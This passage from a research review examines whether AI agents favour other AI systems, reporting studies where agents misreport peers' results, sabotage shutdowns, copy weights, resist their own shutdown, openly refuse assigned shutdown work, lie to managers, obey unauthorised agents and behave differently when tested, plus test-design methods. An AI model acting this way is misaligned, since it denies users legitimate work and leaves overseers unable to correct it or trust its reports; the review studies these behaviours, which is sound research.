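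No published study seems to have made that comparison with current models. In Xie and colleagues' trust game, most models of roughly the same age favoured the human, although expected repayment may have influenced those choices.

### Forced choices between AI and human welfare

In a forced-choice study, researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeat the question for many pairs, and use the answers to estimate how much the model values each outcome. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 23 models and 500 outcomes. The models had to answer A or B to the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Their answers are stated preferences, since nobody gains or loses anything from the choice.

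The method gives each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ²*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 50% when the two utilities are the same and approaches 100% as *x* pulls ahead. For benefits that come in quantities, such as years of healthy life, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities:

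*utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b.*

The exchange rate between two benefits is the number of units of one that have the same utility as one unit of the other.

Suppose a model gives a utility of 1 to a year of healthy life for a human and 0.5 to a year for an AI, each with a variance of 0.25. It will choose the human's year about 76% of the time. If *a*, which multiplies the logarithm of the number of years, is 0.5 for the AI, then 2.7 AI years are worth one human year. If *a* is 0.1, it takes 148 AI years, although the model's choices between single years are the same. An extreme exchange rate may therefore mean only that the model's utility rises slowly with quantity.

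Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. They also report that it valued another AI agent's wellbeing above that of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin, but below that of the middle-class American and seven other public figures, including Malala Yousafzai and Joe Biden. A model that put itself first but an ordinary person ahead of another AI would show something closer to self-preference than to in-group bias.

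Even the self-preference is doubtful, because the prompt described the model's own benefit as something that "you" receive, and a model trained on human writing may have answered as a person would. It is also unclear what a year of healthy life would mean for an AI.

The prompt also doesn't specify that the rejected outcome won't happen, so the model might treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more welcome one, rather than decide who should benefit. When the options make clear that the people in the rejected outcome will die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities become much weaker. Comparisons of AI and human welfare could be just as sensitive to wording.

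### Whether the preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the preferences are meaningful because they are consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method on seven newer models and found similar consistency. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. But the study's outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, not AI and human welfare, and it reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

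A ranking can also fit a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes but fail when those outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in 41% of comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 54% to 74% with reasoning.

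The standard is strict, because one small dip among the six steps counts as a failure. A model that got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 53% of comparisons. The results are therefore compatible with preferences that are mostly orderly but contain frequent small errors. Such errors might not change which of two very different outcomes a model prefers, but they make a precise exchange rate hard to defend. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes about legal rights for AI systems, because an AI either has a right or lacks it, and the test needs outcomes that vary across seven levels. Neither of these 2026 studies therefore retests whether models value AI welfare above human welfare.

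*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested more directly whether models protect their own interests. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the size of the consequence from 0 to 10 and asked 50 times at each level. A model that gave weight to the consequence should have given up points more often as the consequence grew.

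Only five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off of this kind, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. This counts against the idea that models generally place a high and stable value on their own welfare. However, the prompt also gave the model the goal of maximising its points, so a model that kept choosing 3 under threat of deletion may just have been following instructions.

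## Testing whether agents protect or obey other agents at work

A model asked to divide points between two labelled recipients can tell that the test is about how it treats them. Other tests give an agent an ordinary job, such as grading a colleague's output or clearing files from a server, during which it may learn that finishing the job will harm another AI system. These tests show whether agents favour AI systems when nobody has asked them to choose, and when they can help one only by disobeying their user.

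The added realism makes the results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues could label a group of recipients as human without changing the rest of the task. A workplace scenario has a task, a history between two colleagues, a threatened shutdown and a set of company rules, and any of these could cause the behaviour. Replacing the AI colleague with a person changes several of these at once, because nobody can shut a person down or copy them to another server.

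### Peer-preservation

Potter and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that agents sometimes act to keep another AI model from being shut down, even though nobody has told them to, a behaviour they call peer-preservation. The first version of the study, released in spring 2026, covered seven models. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML covered eight: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

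In each scenario, the tested agent works for a fictional AI company. It either evaluates another agent (its peer) or manages a server that holds the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model. If it does the job faithfully, the peer will be shut down. The agent also finds a record of its past work with the peer. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, this record includes a trust score out of ten, which is 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

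Potter and colleagues counted four kinds of misbehaviour: misreporting the peer's results, interfering with the shutdown, complying only when someone seemed to be watching, and copying the peer's weights elsewhere. An agent can misreport a result by mistake, so they give the rate of misreporting as a difference from a baseline.

All eight models protected peers to some degree, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are peaks for particular combinations of model, task and peer, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical model would do this.

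Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a secret one, because the user can see it and give the job to someone else, but it is equally strong evidence of favouritism.

A peer's presence also changed how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with it in 1% of trials without a peer and 31% with one. Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found even larger increases, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. This could be a kind of loyalty, since Gemini 3 Flash reasoned in one of Potter and colleagues' trials that its peer would "lose its partner". But adding a partner might also make a routine task read like a story about a relationship, and a human partner might have had the same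 effect.

### How well the rates hold up

The replication covered five of the eight models and confirmed the main pattern. In most scenarios, agents protected a peer more when the two had worked well together. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues then reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up and could not reproduce their published figures either. Google may have altered the model since, so the 99.7% may no longer describe it.

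The rates also depend on factors unrelated to the peer. In the replication, allowing longer reasoning raised peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Among five Qwen3.5 models, peer-preservation generally fell as model size increased, though unevenly. A difference between two models in these tests may therefore come from how much each one reasons rather than from how it regards other AI systems.

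Potter and colleagues also tested some scenarios in two programs that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied a peer's weights, so the behaviour does not depend on unusual research software, though the company, the peer and the shutdown were all invented.

### A human colleague in the same position

Agents show in-group bias if they protect an AI peer more than they would protect a human in the same position. The original experiments couldn't show this because the colleague at risk was always an AI. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn in April that the team had not yet studied whether models would scheme to save human employees from dismissal.

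The replication ran that comparison by keeping the task and history the same but replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the agent gave them a low score. None of the four models tested treated the human and the AI significantly differently. The agents seem to have understood whether they were grading a human or an AI. A separate model that read only the agents' reports identified the human as a person in at least 99.8% of runs and the AI as an AI in at least 95.7%.

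This is the best available evidence on whether peer-preservation is in-group bias. It suggests that peer-preservation mostly isn't, but it can't rule out a moderate bias. The replication reports 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 in another. If both true rates were near 50%, the difference between two conditions would be uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction with 50 runs each, or 14 with 100. The replication could easily miss a gap like the 5.6 points that Soffer and colleagues found between AI and human advisers.

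The two losses may not be equal either. If a model rates dismissal as much worse than shutdown but protects the human and the AI equally often, it is giving extra weight to the AI's interests. If it rates shutdown as something like death, protecting them equally gives extra weight to the human's interests. A closer comparison would have both colleagues face the same loss, such as removal from a project or the closure of a work account.

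The server scenarios need a different comparison. An agent told to clear a server could find an AI's weights in one version, the only copy of a human colleague's work in another, and a valuable scientific dataset in a third. If it rescued all three equally often, it would be protecting whatever can't be replaced, as a careful employee might. No published study seems to have included the dataset, so we can't yet tell how much of the copying has to do with AI.

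### Choosing between a human and an android

A forced choice between a human and an AI should reveal a preference more easily than two separate rates. Potter and colleagues also tested a choice between an AI peer and a human partner. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models, most from 2025 or earlier, in the role of an android and gave them three such dilemmas. The model could sacrifice another android to save a human in the first, and to get information that could save a human in the second. In the third, it had to shoot the android to get vital information. The table shows how often five of the models put human interests first.

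| Model | Save a human | Obtain life-saving information | Shoot for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 98% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 94% | 61% | 1% |

All 12 models chose the human at least 94% of the time in the first dilemma, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for AI systems. Yet seven of them refused more often than not to shoot the android. Li and colleagues conclude that the models stop putting humans first when the context changes.

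A simpler explanation is that the models object to shooting anyone. The third dilemma makes the model commit the violence itself, and it had no version with a human victim. A model that would also refuse to shoot a person for the same information has shown no favouritism towards androids. The scene comes from a video game, *Detroit: Become Human*, so the models may have been repeating what they had read about it.

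### Why agents might protect a peer

Potter and colleagues have been cautious about motives. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes them as suggesting either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or "something resembling AI solidarity". Their research group wrote in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that the term peer-preservation describes behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness or genuine intent. The developers of the tested models do not seem to have replied publicly.

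Outside researchers mostly questioned the interpretation. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said the result was unsurprising because models learn from human data and "humans are protective by default". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more robust to say that models are "just doing weird things". Other critics suggested that the models had recognised they were in a simulation and behaved accordingly.

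If the models were playing a part, the behaviour should weaken in duller scenarios that don't resemble a story. The replication offers some indirect evidence on whether they were. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so it had not simply misunderstood the job. But a model playing a loyal colleague would write the same kind of justification. The 99% figure also depends on another model, GPT-4.1-mini, having classified the reasoning correctly.

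Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that models in earlier shutdown experiments resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language, so this common criticism applies less well to their study.

Agents may also dislike irreversible deletion, which would explain why they copied weights. Kahn suggests that in Claude models this dislike may come from their written constitution, which says that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models. But a dislike of deletion doesn't explain the leniency towards human employees, because dismissing someone deletes nothing.

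Loyalty to anyone with a shared history fits the results better. In both the original experiments and the replication, agents protected peers more when their past relationship was better, and they also protected human colleagues with the same history. A good working relationship is a relevant difference under the definition of in-group bias, so rewarding it would not count as bias. History can't explain everything, since agents also gave uncooperative peers some protection, but a general reluctance to harm others could explain the rest. An agent that inflates grades for these reasons would still be an unreliable evaluator of both humans and AI systems.

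Some models also treat subordinate AIs in ways that would be hard to reconcile with solidarity among AI systems. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put models in charge of another AI that refused to complete a task. Every manager model not made by Anthropic eventually threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also lied that the subordinate had finished the work. Anthropic's models did neither. Gemini models thus appear among the most protective in one set of experiments but were coercive in this one. The other party was an AI in both cases, but the relationship and the job were different.

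### Obeying other agents

A 2025 security study found that some models carried out requests from other agents that they had refused when a user made them. These models might trust AI systems more than people, or their refusal training might not cover requests from agents.

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests partly by training them on examples. If nearly all the requests in these examples come from users, the model may learn to be more careful with users than with text from other sources. It would then obey another agent for the same reason it would obey a human colleague's forwarded message or an instruction in a document. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested also deferred to a lookup tool, which is not an AI system.

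Comparing a user with an agent can't separate these explanations, because both the sender's identity and the route change. The test also needs a human colleague who isn't the user and whose messages reach the model in the same way as the agent's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 5% of a user's harmful requests and 60% of another agent's. If it also complies with 60% of the colleague's, the whole gap comes from the route. If it complies with only 20% of the colleague's, 40 points of the gap depend on whether the sender is an AI, and the researcher can then test whether the model treats agents as more likely to have permission.

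In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked agents to carry out requests from people who were not their owners, some of whom the owner had never mentioned. The agents agreed to most requests, even those that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner, and in one case disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked plainly suspicious. Since agents also readily obey unauthorised humans, their obedience to other agents more likely reflects a general failure to check authority than a special trust in AI. The comparison is loose, however, because these requests mostly looked harmless, while the security study used requests that models had recognised as harmful when they came from users.

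### Status between agents

In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Burton (2026) reported for *Science News* that lower-status AI systems are more likely to follow harmful requests. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) measured this effect in simulated conversations between two agents with unequal jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In one experiment, one agent made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. In another, one agent tried to change the other's mind.

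| Model | Complied with lower-ranked agent | Complied with higher-ranked agent | Persuaded by lower-ranked agent | Persuaded by higher-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 18.2% |

All six models in the study complied more often with the higher-ranked agent, by between 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points. These gaps are small in absolute terms, although GPT-4.1's compliance rose by more than half. GPT-5 judged the conversations, and in a sample, human checkers disagreed with roughly a fifth of its verdicts. Such errors would tend to obscure a real gap if they were equally common for both ranks, but could create one if GPT-5 was biased towards judging that subordinates had obeyed.

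The agents were playing people, so the results show that models reproduce human hierarchy, but they don't show how models regard an AI with authority over them. The results still matter for tests of AI favouritism, because a coordinating agent that hands out tasks outranks a worker agent. If a researcher compares the worker's obedience to this coordinator with its obedience to a human colleague of its own rank, any difference may come from authority rather than favouritism, so the human and the AI need to hold the same position.

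Ability can matter more than assigned rank. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) paired models of unequal ability and found that the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials, whichever status the researchers gave it. If the stronger model was usually right, this deference was warranted. When the weaker model had the higher status, both models deferred to each other about equally often, so status alone did not make it dominant.

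Agents can also act together because they share a goal. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated during a security test and about 700 joined an attack on another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored. Agents can pursue that goal together without favouring AI systems over humans.

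## Designing and checking a full test, with a worked example

Hidden-authorship tests vary only who wrote a text, and most advice tests vary only the stated source. If a model favours AI-written text but marks down anything labelled AI, each kind of test will detect only one of these tendencies, and the results will seem to conflict. A crossed design varies the true author and the stated author separately, so it can measure both tendencies in one experiment.

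### The crossed design

Suppose a researcher wants to test a shopping agent. For each product, a person and an AI each write a description from the same list of facts. The agent sees one of these descriptions next to a rival product's description, which has no label and never changes, and chooses which product to buy. A line above the tested description says that a human or an AI wrote it. Either description can carry either label, which gives four combinations, two with true labels and two with false ones.

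Leaving one option unlabelled makes the results easier to interpret. Haverals and Martin also used true and false labels, but they always paired a passage labelled human with one labelled AI. A model's choice of the "human" passage could therefore reflect a bias towards the human label or a bias against the AI label.

The design also needs an arm (one version of the experiment) with no labels, to show whether the human label raises a product's chances or the AI label lowers them. In a same-model arm, the label attributes the description to "another copy of you". The researcher should put this label on both the model's own text and another AI's, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of a familiar style.

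Both labels should state the same expertise, such as "the shop's human copywriter" and "the shop's AI copywriter", because expertise made a large difference in the advice tests by Bajaj and Tiganj. But unequal credentials don't always explain a preference for one label. Haverals and Martin first labelled the human passages with a famous author's name, then repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". They also tried "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The models favoured the human label by a similar margin each time.

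When a label names a particular AI model, that model's reputation can affect the score. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labelled with more capable models' names. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also scored answers higher when they were labelled with an old Claude model's name than with GPT-4o's. A same-model label should therefore be compared with a label that describes an equally capable AI.

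Finally, the researcher shows each pair of products in both orders, words the prompt in several ways and has people make the same choices. This human baseline should include many more people than the 13 research assistants in the study by Laurito and colleagues.

### Separating the effects of style and label

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how often the agent chooses the product with the tested description.

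| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| AI text | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Average | 57% | 52% | |

The style effect compares the rows, and the AI-label effect compares the columns:

*style effect = 61 − 48 = +13 points*

*AI-label effect = 52 − 57 = −5 points*

The agent favours AI prose but marks down the AI label. A study that used only true labels would compare 58% with 50% and report an 8-point preference for AI. That figure is the sum of the two effects, so it would hide their opposite signs.

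The interaction is the difference between the label's effect on AI text and its effect on human text:

*interaction = (58 − 64) − (46 − 50) = −2 points*

The AI label costs AI text six points and human text four.

If human judges show a style effect of +8 points, the agent's effect exceeds theirs by 13 − 8 = 5 points. Only this excess counts as evidence of a bias towards AI writing. The label effect doesn't need this correction because the text is identical under both labels, but it could still reflect a belief that AI systems make more mistakes in product descriptions. To test this, the researcher can tell the agent how accurate each author's earlier descriptions were.

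Now suppose that the agent chooses unlabelled human text 49% of the time and unlabelled AI text 63%. The human label then raises each rate by one point, while the AI label lowers the rate by three points for human text and five for AI text. Most of the difference between the two labels therefore comes from the AI label lowering the rates. If the agent chooses AI text labelled "another copy of you" 61% of the time, it chooses that text more often than when the label just says AI, but less often than when the label says human.

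### How position bias hides a preference

Showing every pair in both orders stops position from favouring either option overall, but it doesn't recover a preference that position bias has hidden. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model picks the first item 80% of the time and picks AI text in 90% of the remaining choices. The AI text comes first in half of the trials, so the model appears to choose it only 58% of the time:

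*0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 90% = 40% + 18% = 58%*

This calculation assumes that position alone decides 80% of choices. The model would also pick the first item in half of the other 20%, which it decides on content, so its observed rate of picking the first item would be 90%. If the observed rate is 80%, position decides only about 60% of choices, and the model would choose AI text 66% of the time.

Biases of this size do occur. In Laurito and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 picked the first product in 75% of valid choices and Llama 3 70B did so in 83%. The smaller Llama 3 8B picked the second option 83% of the time when choosing between paper abstracts.

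Position bias shrinks every effect in the crossed design. If position determines 40% of the shopping agent's choices, a measured label effect of −5 points corresponds to about −8 points in the choices that content determines. Position bias can also distort the comparison with people, who may be less affected by order. Researchers should report how often each model's choice changes when the order is reversed. They can also have the model score each option in a separate conversation, which removes the order.

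### How many trials the test needs

A researcher who wants to detect a label effect of five points has to decide how often the test may miss it. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of that size four times in five. For choice rates near 50%, the calculation is

*trials per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.*

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both arms. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many trials.

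In the crossed design, each label appears on both human and AI text, so 785 trials in each of the four combinations are enough to measure the label effect. The same 3,140 trials also measure the style effect.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Asking a model about one product ten times produces ten answers, but they share whatever makes that product appealing or unappealing. If the description is unusually persuasive, most of the ten will favour it. A within-item correlation measures how much alike such answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers about different products) to 1 (identical). With ten answers per product and a correlation of 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of

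*1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,*

from 1,570 to about 5,800 answers per arm.

A researcher who overlooked this might ask about 157 products ten times each and count 1,570 trials. Those trials would contain only as much information as 424 independent ones, so the smallest effect the test could reliably detect would be 9.6 points instead of 5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found errors of this kind in real data. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

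Pairing recovers much of the loss. If every arm uses the same products, the researcher can subtract one arm's result from the other's for each product, which largely cancels out the product's general appeal. Pairing helps more when a product's appeal under one label closely matches its appeal under the other. The table applies Miller's formula to the five-point effect, with the within-item correlation still at 0.3.

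| Design | Products per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different products in each arm, one answer each | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| Different products in each arm, ten answers each | 580 | 5,800 |
| Same products, ten answers each, appeal correlated at 0.5 | 345 | 3,450 |
| Same products, ten answers each, appeal correlated at 0.9 | 157 | 1,570 |
| Same products, one answer each, appeal correlated at 0.9 | 1,150 | 1,150 |

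A correlation of 0.9 is plausible when only the label changes, but the correlation between human and AI text would probably be lower. Repeated answers are useful when products are scarce, because asking a model again is easier than finding another product with a good human description.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because it changes what the test measures. A model that would choose the AI text 60% of the time for every product might choose it every time at temperature zero, which would make a slight preference look absolute.

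A test large enough to detect the label effect may be too small for other comparisons. With 785 independent trials per combination, the label effect in the worked example has a 95% margin of about 3.5 points, so the measured −5 is distinguishable from zero. The interaction has a margin of about seven points, so the measured −2 could easily be chance. Detecting an interaction that small would take about 19,600 trials per combination. The comparison with the human baseline is often even less precise. If people make 200 independent judgements per combination, the model's five-point excess over the human baseline has a margin of about eight points, and the test can't show whether the model is more biased than people.

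When a test finds no effect, the researcher should say how large an effect it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If a label effect of −1 has an interval from −4 to +2, the test has ruled out effects larger than four points but not a smaller bias.

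Kaplan also checked the method by testing each model against itself. The true difference was zero, and on one set of questions the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. A researcher can do the same here by running the human-label arm twice. If the two runs differ by four or five points, a label effect of five points is little evidence of bias.

### Whether the model believes the label

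Half of the labels in the crossed design are false, and a model may recognise some of them as false. If it recognises one in five and treats those texts according to their true author, a true label effect of −6.25 points would be measured as −5, and a true style effect of 14.25 would be measured as 13. Researchers could not detect this problem from the four choice rates, because a model that had weaker preferences and recognised no false labels could produce exactly the same rates.

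The researcher therefore has to check directly whether the model believes the label. After the model has chosen, the researcher can ask it, in a copy of the conversation, who wrote the description and how certain it is. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting later choices. If the model often names the wrong author under one label, that arm of the experiment hasn't tested what it was meant to test.

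Leaving out the trials in which the model doubted the label would create a new bias. The model is most likely to doubt a false label when the text's style shows whether a human or an AI wrote it, so the false-label arms would lose their most typical human and AI descriptions while the true-label arms kept theirs. It is better to report the results for all trials alongside the rate of disbelief.

A model's written reasoning can reveal some of its doubts about what it has been told, but reasoning that expresses no doubt is weak evidence that the model believes it. When Long and Teplica told models that they were playing against themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 commented on the repeated "reminders" in only 41 of 18,000 rounds. Long and Teplica suspected that the reminders had made the models sceptical in other rounds too.

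Asking a model to explain its choice is even less reliable. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model judged the same two passages with true and swapped labels. The models changed their choice in 32.5% of pairs and often changed their reasons to match. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in a science-fiction passage labelled human, but called the same words excessive when the passage was labelled AI. Someone who read only one of these explanations would think the choice depended on the vocabulary.

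### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They measured success as the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

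Models rarely mention unprompted that they might be in a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) checked the written reasoning of 15 models for signs that they thought they were being evaluated. In 11 of them, such signs appeared in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones. A model may therefore detect that a prompt looks like a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

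The evidence on whether this changes behaviour is mixed. Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on a particular side of a threshold, and most models shifted their estimates towards that side. When the prompt also said that it was part of an evaluation, the shift was smaller in almost every model. It nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

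Kaplan, however, found no relation between how test-like a question looked and how much a model's answers to it changed after harmful training. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The explicit sentence in the giraffe experiment may have had a larger effect because it told the models that someone was examining their behaviour, which could work as an instruction to be careful.

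In the shopping test, the researcher can add such a sentence to a random half of the trials. If the label effect shrinks from −5 to near zero, the agent behaves differently when told it is being tested, and the result may not carry over to real shops. If the effect stays the same, either it doesn't depend on whether the agent treats the trial as a test, or the agent was already treating every trial as one.

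To tell these apart, the researcher can show the agent its own transcripts in a new conversation and ask whether they came from a test. Li and colleagues provide 20 questions for this purpose. Some are indirect, such as asking whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world. The question may make the agent suspect a test, so the agent should also judge transcripts of real shopping for comparison, preferably by models from the same company. The researcher should also check the wording for each model, because questions that work well for one can do little better than chance for another.

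If "written by an AI" is the only unusual line in the prompt, the model may also infer that the researcher is studying bias against AI and answer accordingly. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of human writers, describes three common precautions: showing each participant only one version, describing the study's purpose more broadly, and asking afterwards what they thought it was about. All three work with models, and starting a new conversation for every trial ensures that the model sees only one version. The researcher can also place the label among ordinary details, such as the delivery time and the seller's location, so that it stands out less.

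Guessing an experiment's purpose may affect people less than researchers feared. The same study cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the results. This may not hold for models, since many of them reacted strongly to one sentence about an evaluation.

### Wording and settings

A prompt's wording can decide the sign of an effect, as it did for some of the own-name effects that Long and Teplica measured. Suppose the researcher words the shopping prompt in six ways and finds label effects of −9, −7, −6, −4, −3 and −1 points. The average is −5, and the 95% interval across wordings runs from about −8 to −2. If the effects were instead −14, −10, −8, −4, +2 and +4, the average would still be −5, but the interval would run from about −12 to +2. More trials with the same six prompts would barely narrow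 it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of wording. With only one wording, the researcher couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, can matter as much. Betley and colleagues repeated the giraffe experiment and similar tasks with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, and the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell by more than half. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" to the user's message had little effect on Opus 4.7. A test of a shopping agent should therefore use the system prompt the agent has in the shop.

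Reasoning is another setting to vary, because a result found with it on may not hold with it off, and vice versa. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and measured how often it turned down unneeded resources or powers. With reasoning off, it turned them down 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning on, the two were almost indistinguishable. In Soffer and colleagues' advice experiment, the gap between AI and human advisers also nearly disappeared when models reasoned first.

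### Multiple comparisons and model updates

A study of ten models on two tasks makes 20 comparisons for the label effect alone. If no model had any bias and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. Holm's method corrects for this. It requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest to be below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison the researcher ran, including those that would otherwise go unreported.

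It would be easy to pick a misleading result from Haverals and Martin's larger experiment. Across its 196 combinations of judging model and writing model, the swing towards work labelled human averaged +25.8 points and ranged from −6.7 to +70. Each combination rested on about 30 passages per condition, which leaves a standard error of around ten points, so the −6.7 alone is weak evidence that the judge preferred work labelled AI.

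Models can also change during a study. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Even an unchanged model can give slightly different results on different machines, and Kaplan's readings varied by up to three points between servers. If the researcher ran all the human-label trials on Monday and all the AI-label trials on Friday, a difference that large could explain much of a five-point effect.

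Mixing the arms at random within each session prevents this, because any change affects all of them equally. The researcher should also record the exact model version and rerun a small fixed set of trials at the start and end of the study to detect an update. These steps don't ensure that the result will hold for other models. When Bo and colleagues repeated their ratings on newer models, the preference for human experts had disappeared.

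## Finding the cause: training data, self-similarity and learned norms

Bo and colleagues found that newer models no longer rated human experts above algorithms, but they couldn't tell whether newer training text or better reasoning had caused the change. Most tests of AI favouritism have the same limitation because they vary only the prompt. To find a cause, researchers have to change a model's training, compare versions of it from different stages of training, or examine its internal activity.

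Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. A bias for or against AI systems could enter at either stage. It could also come from the resemblance between one AI system and another, regardless of how the training text portrayed them.

### Text about users and text about AI

If training text causes a bias, changing the text should change the bias. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They further trained copies of the model, each on about 12,000 invented news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads about people who use AI assistants.

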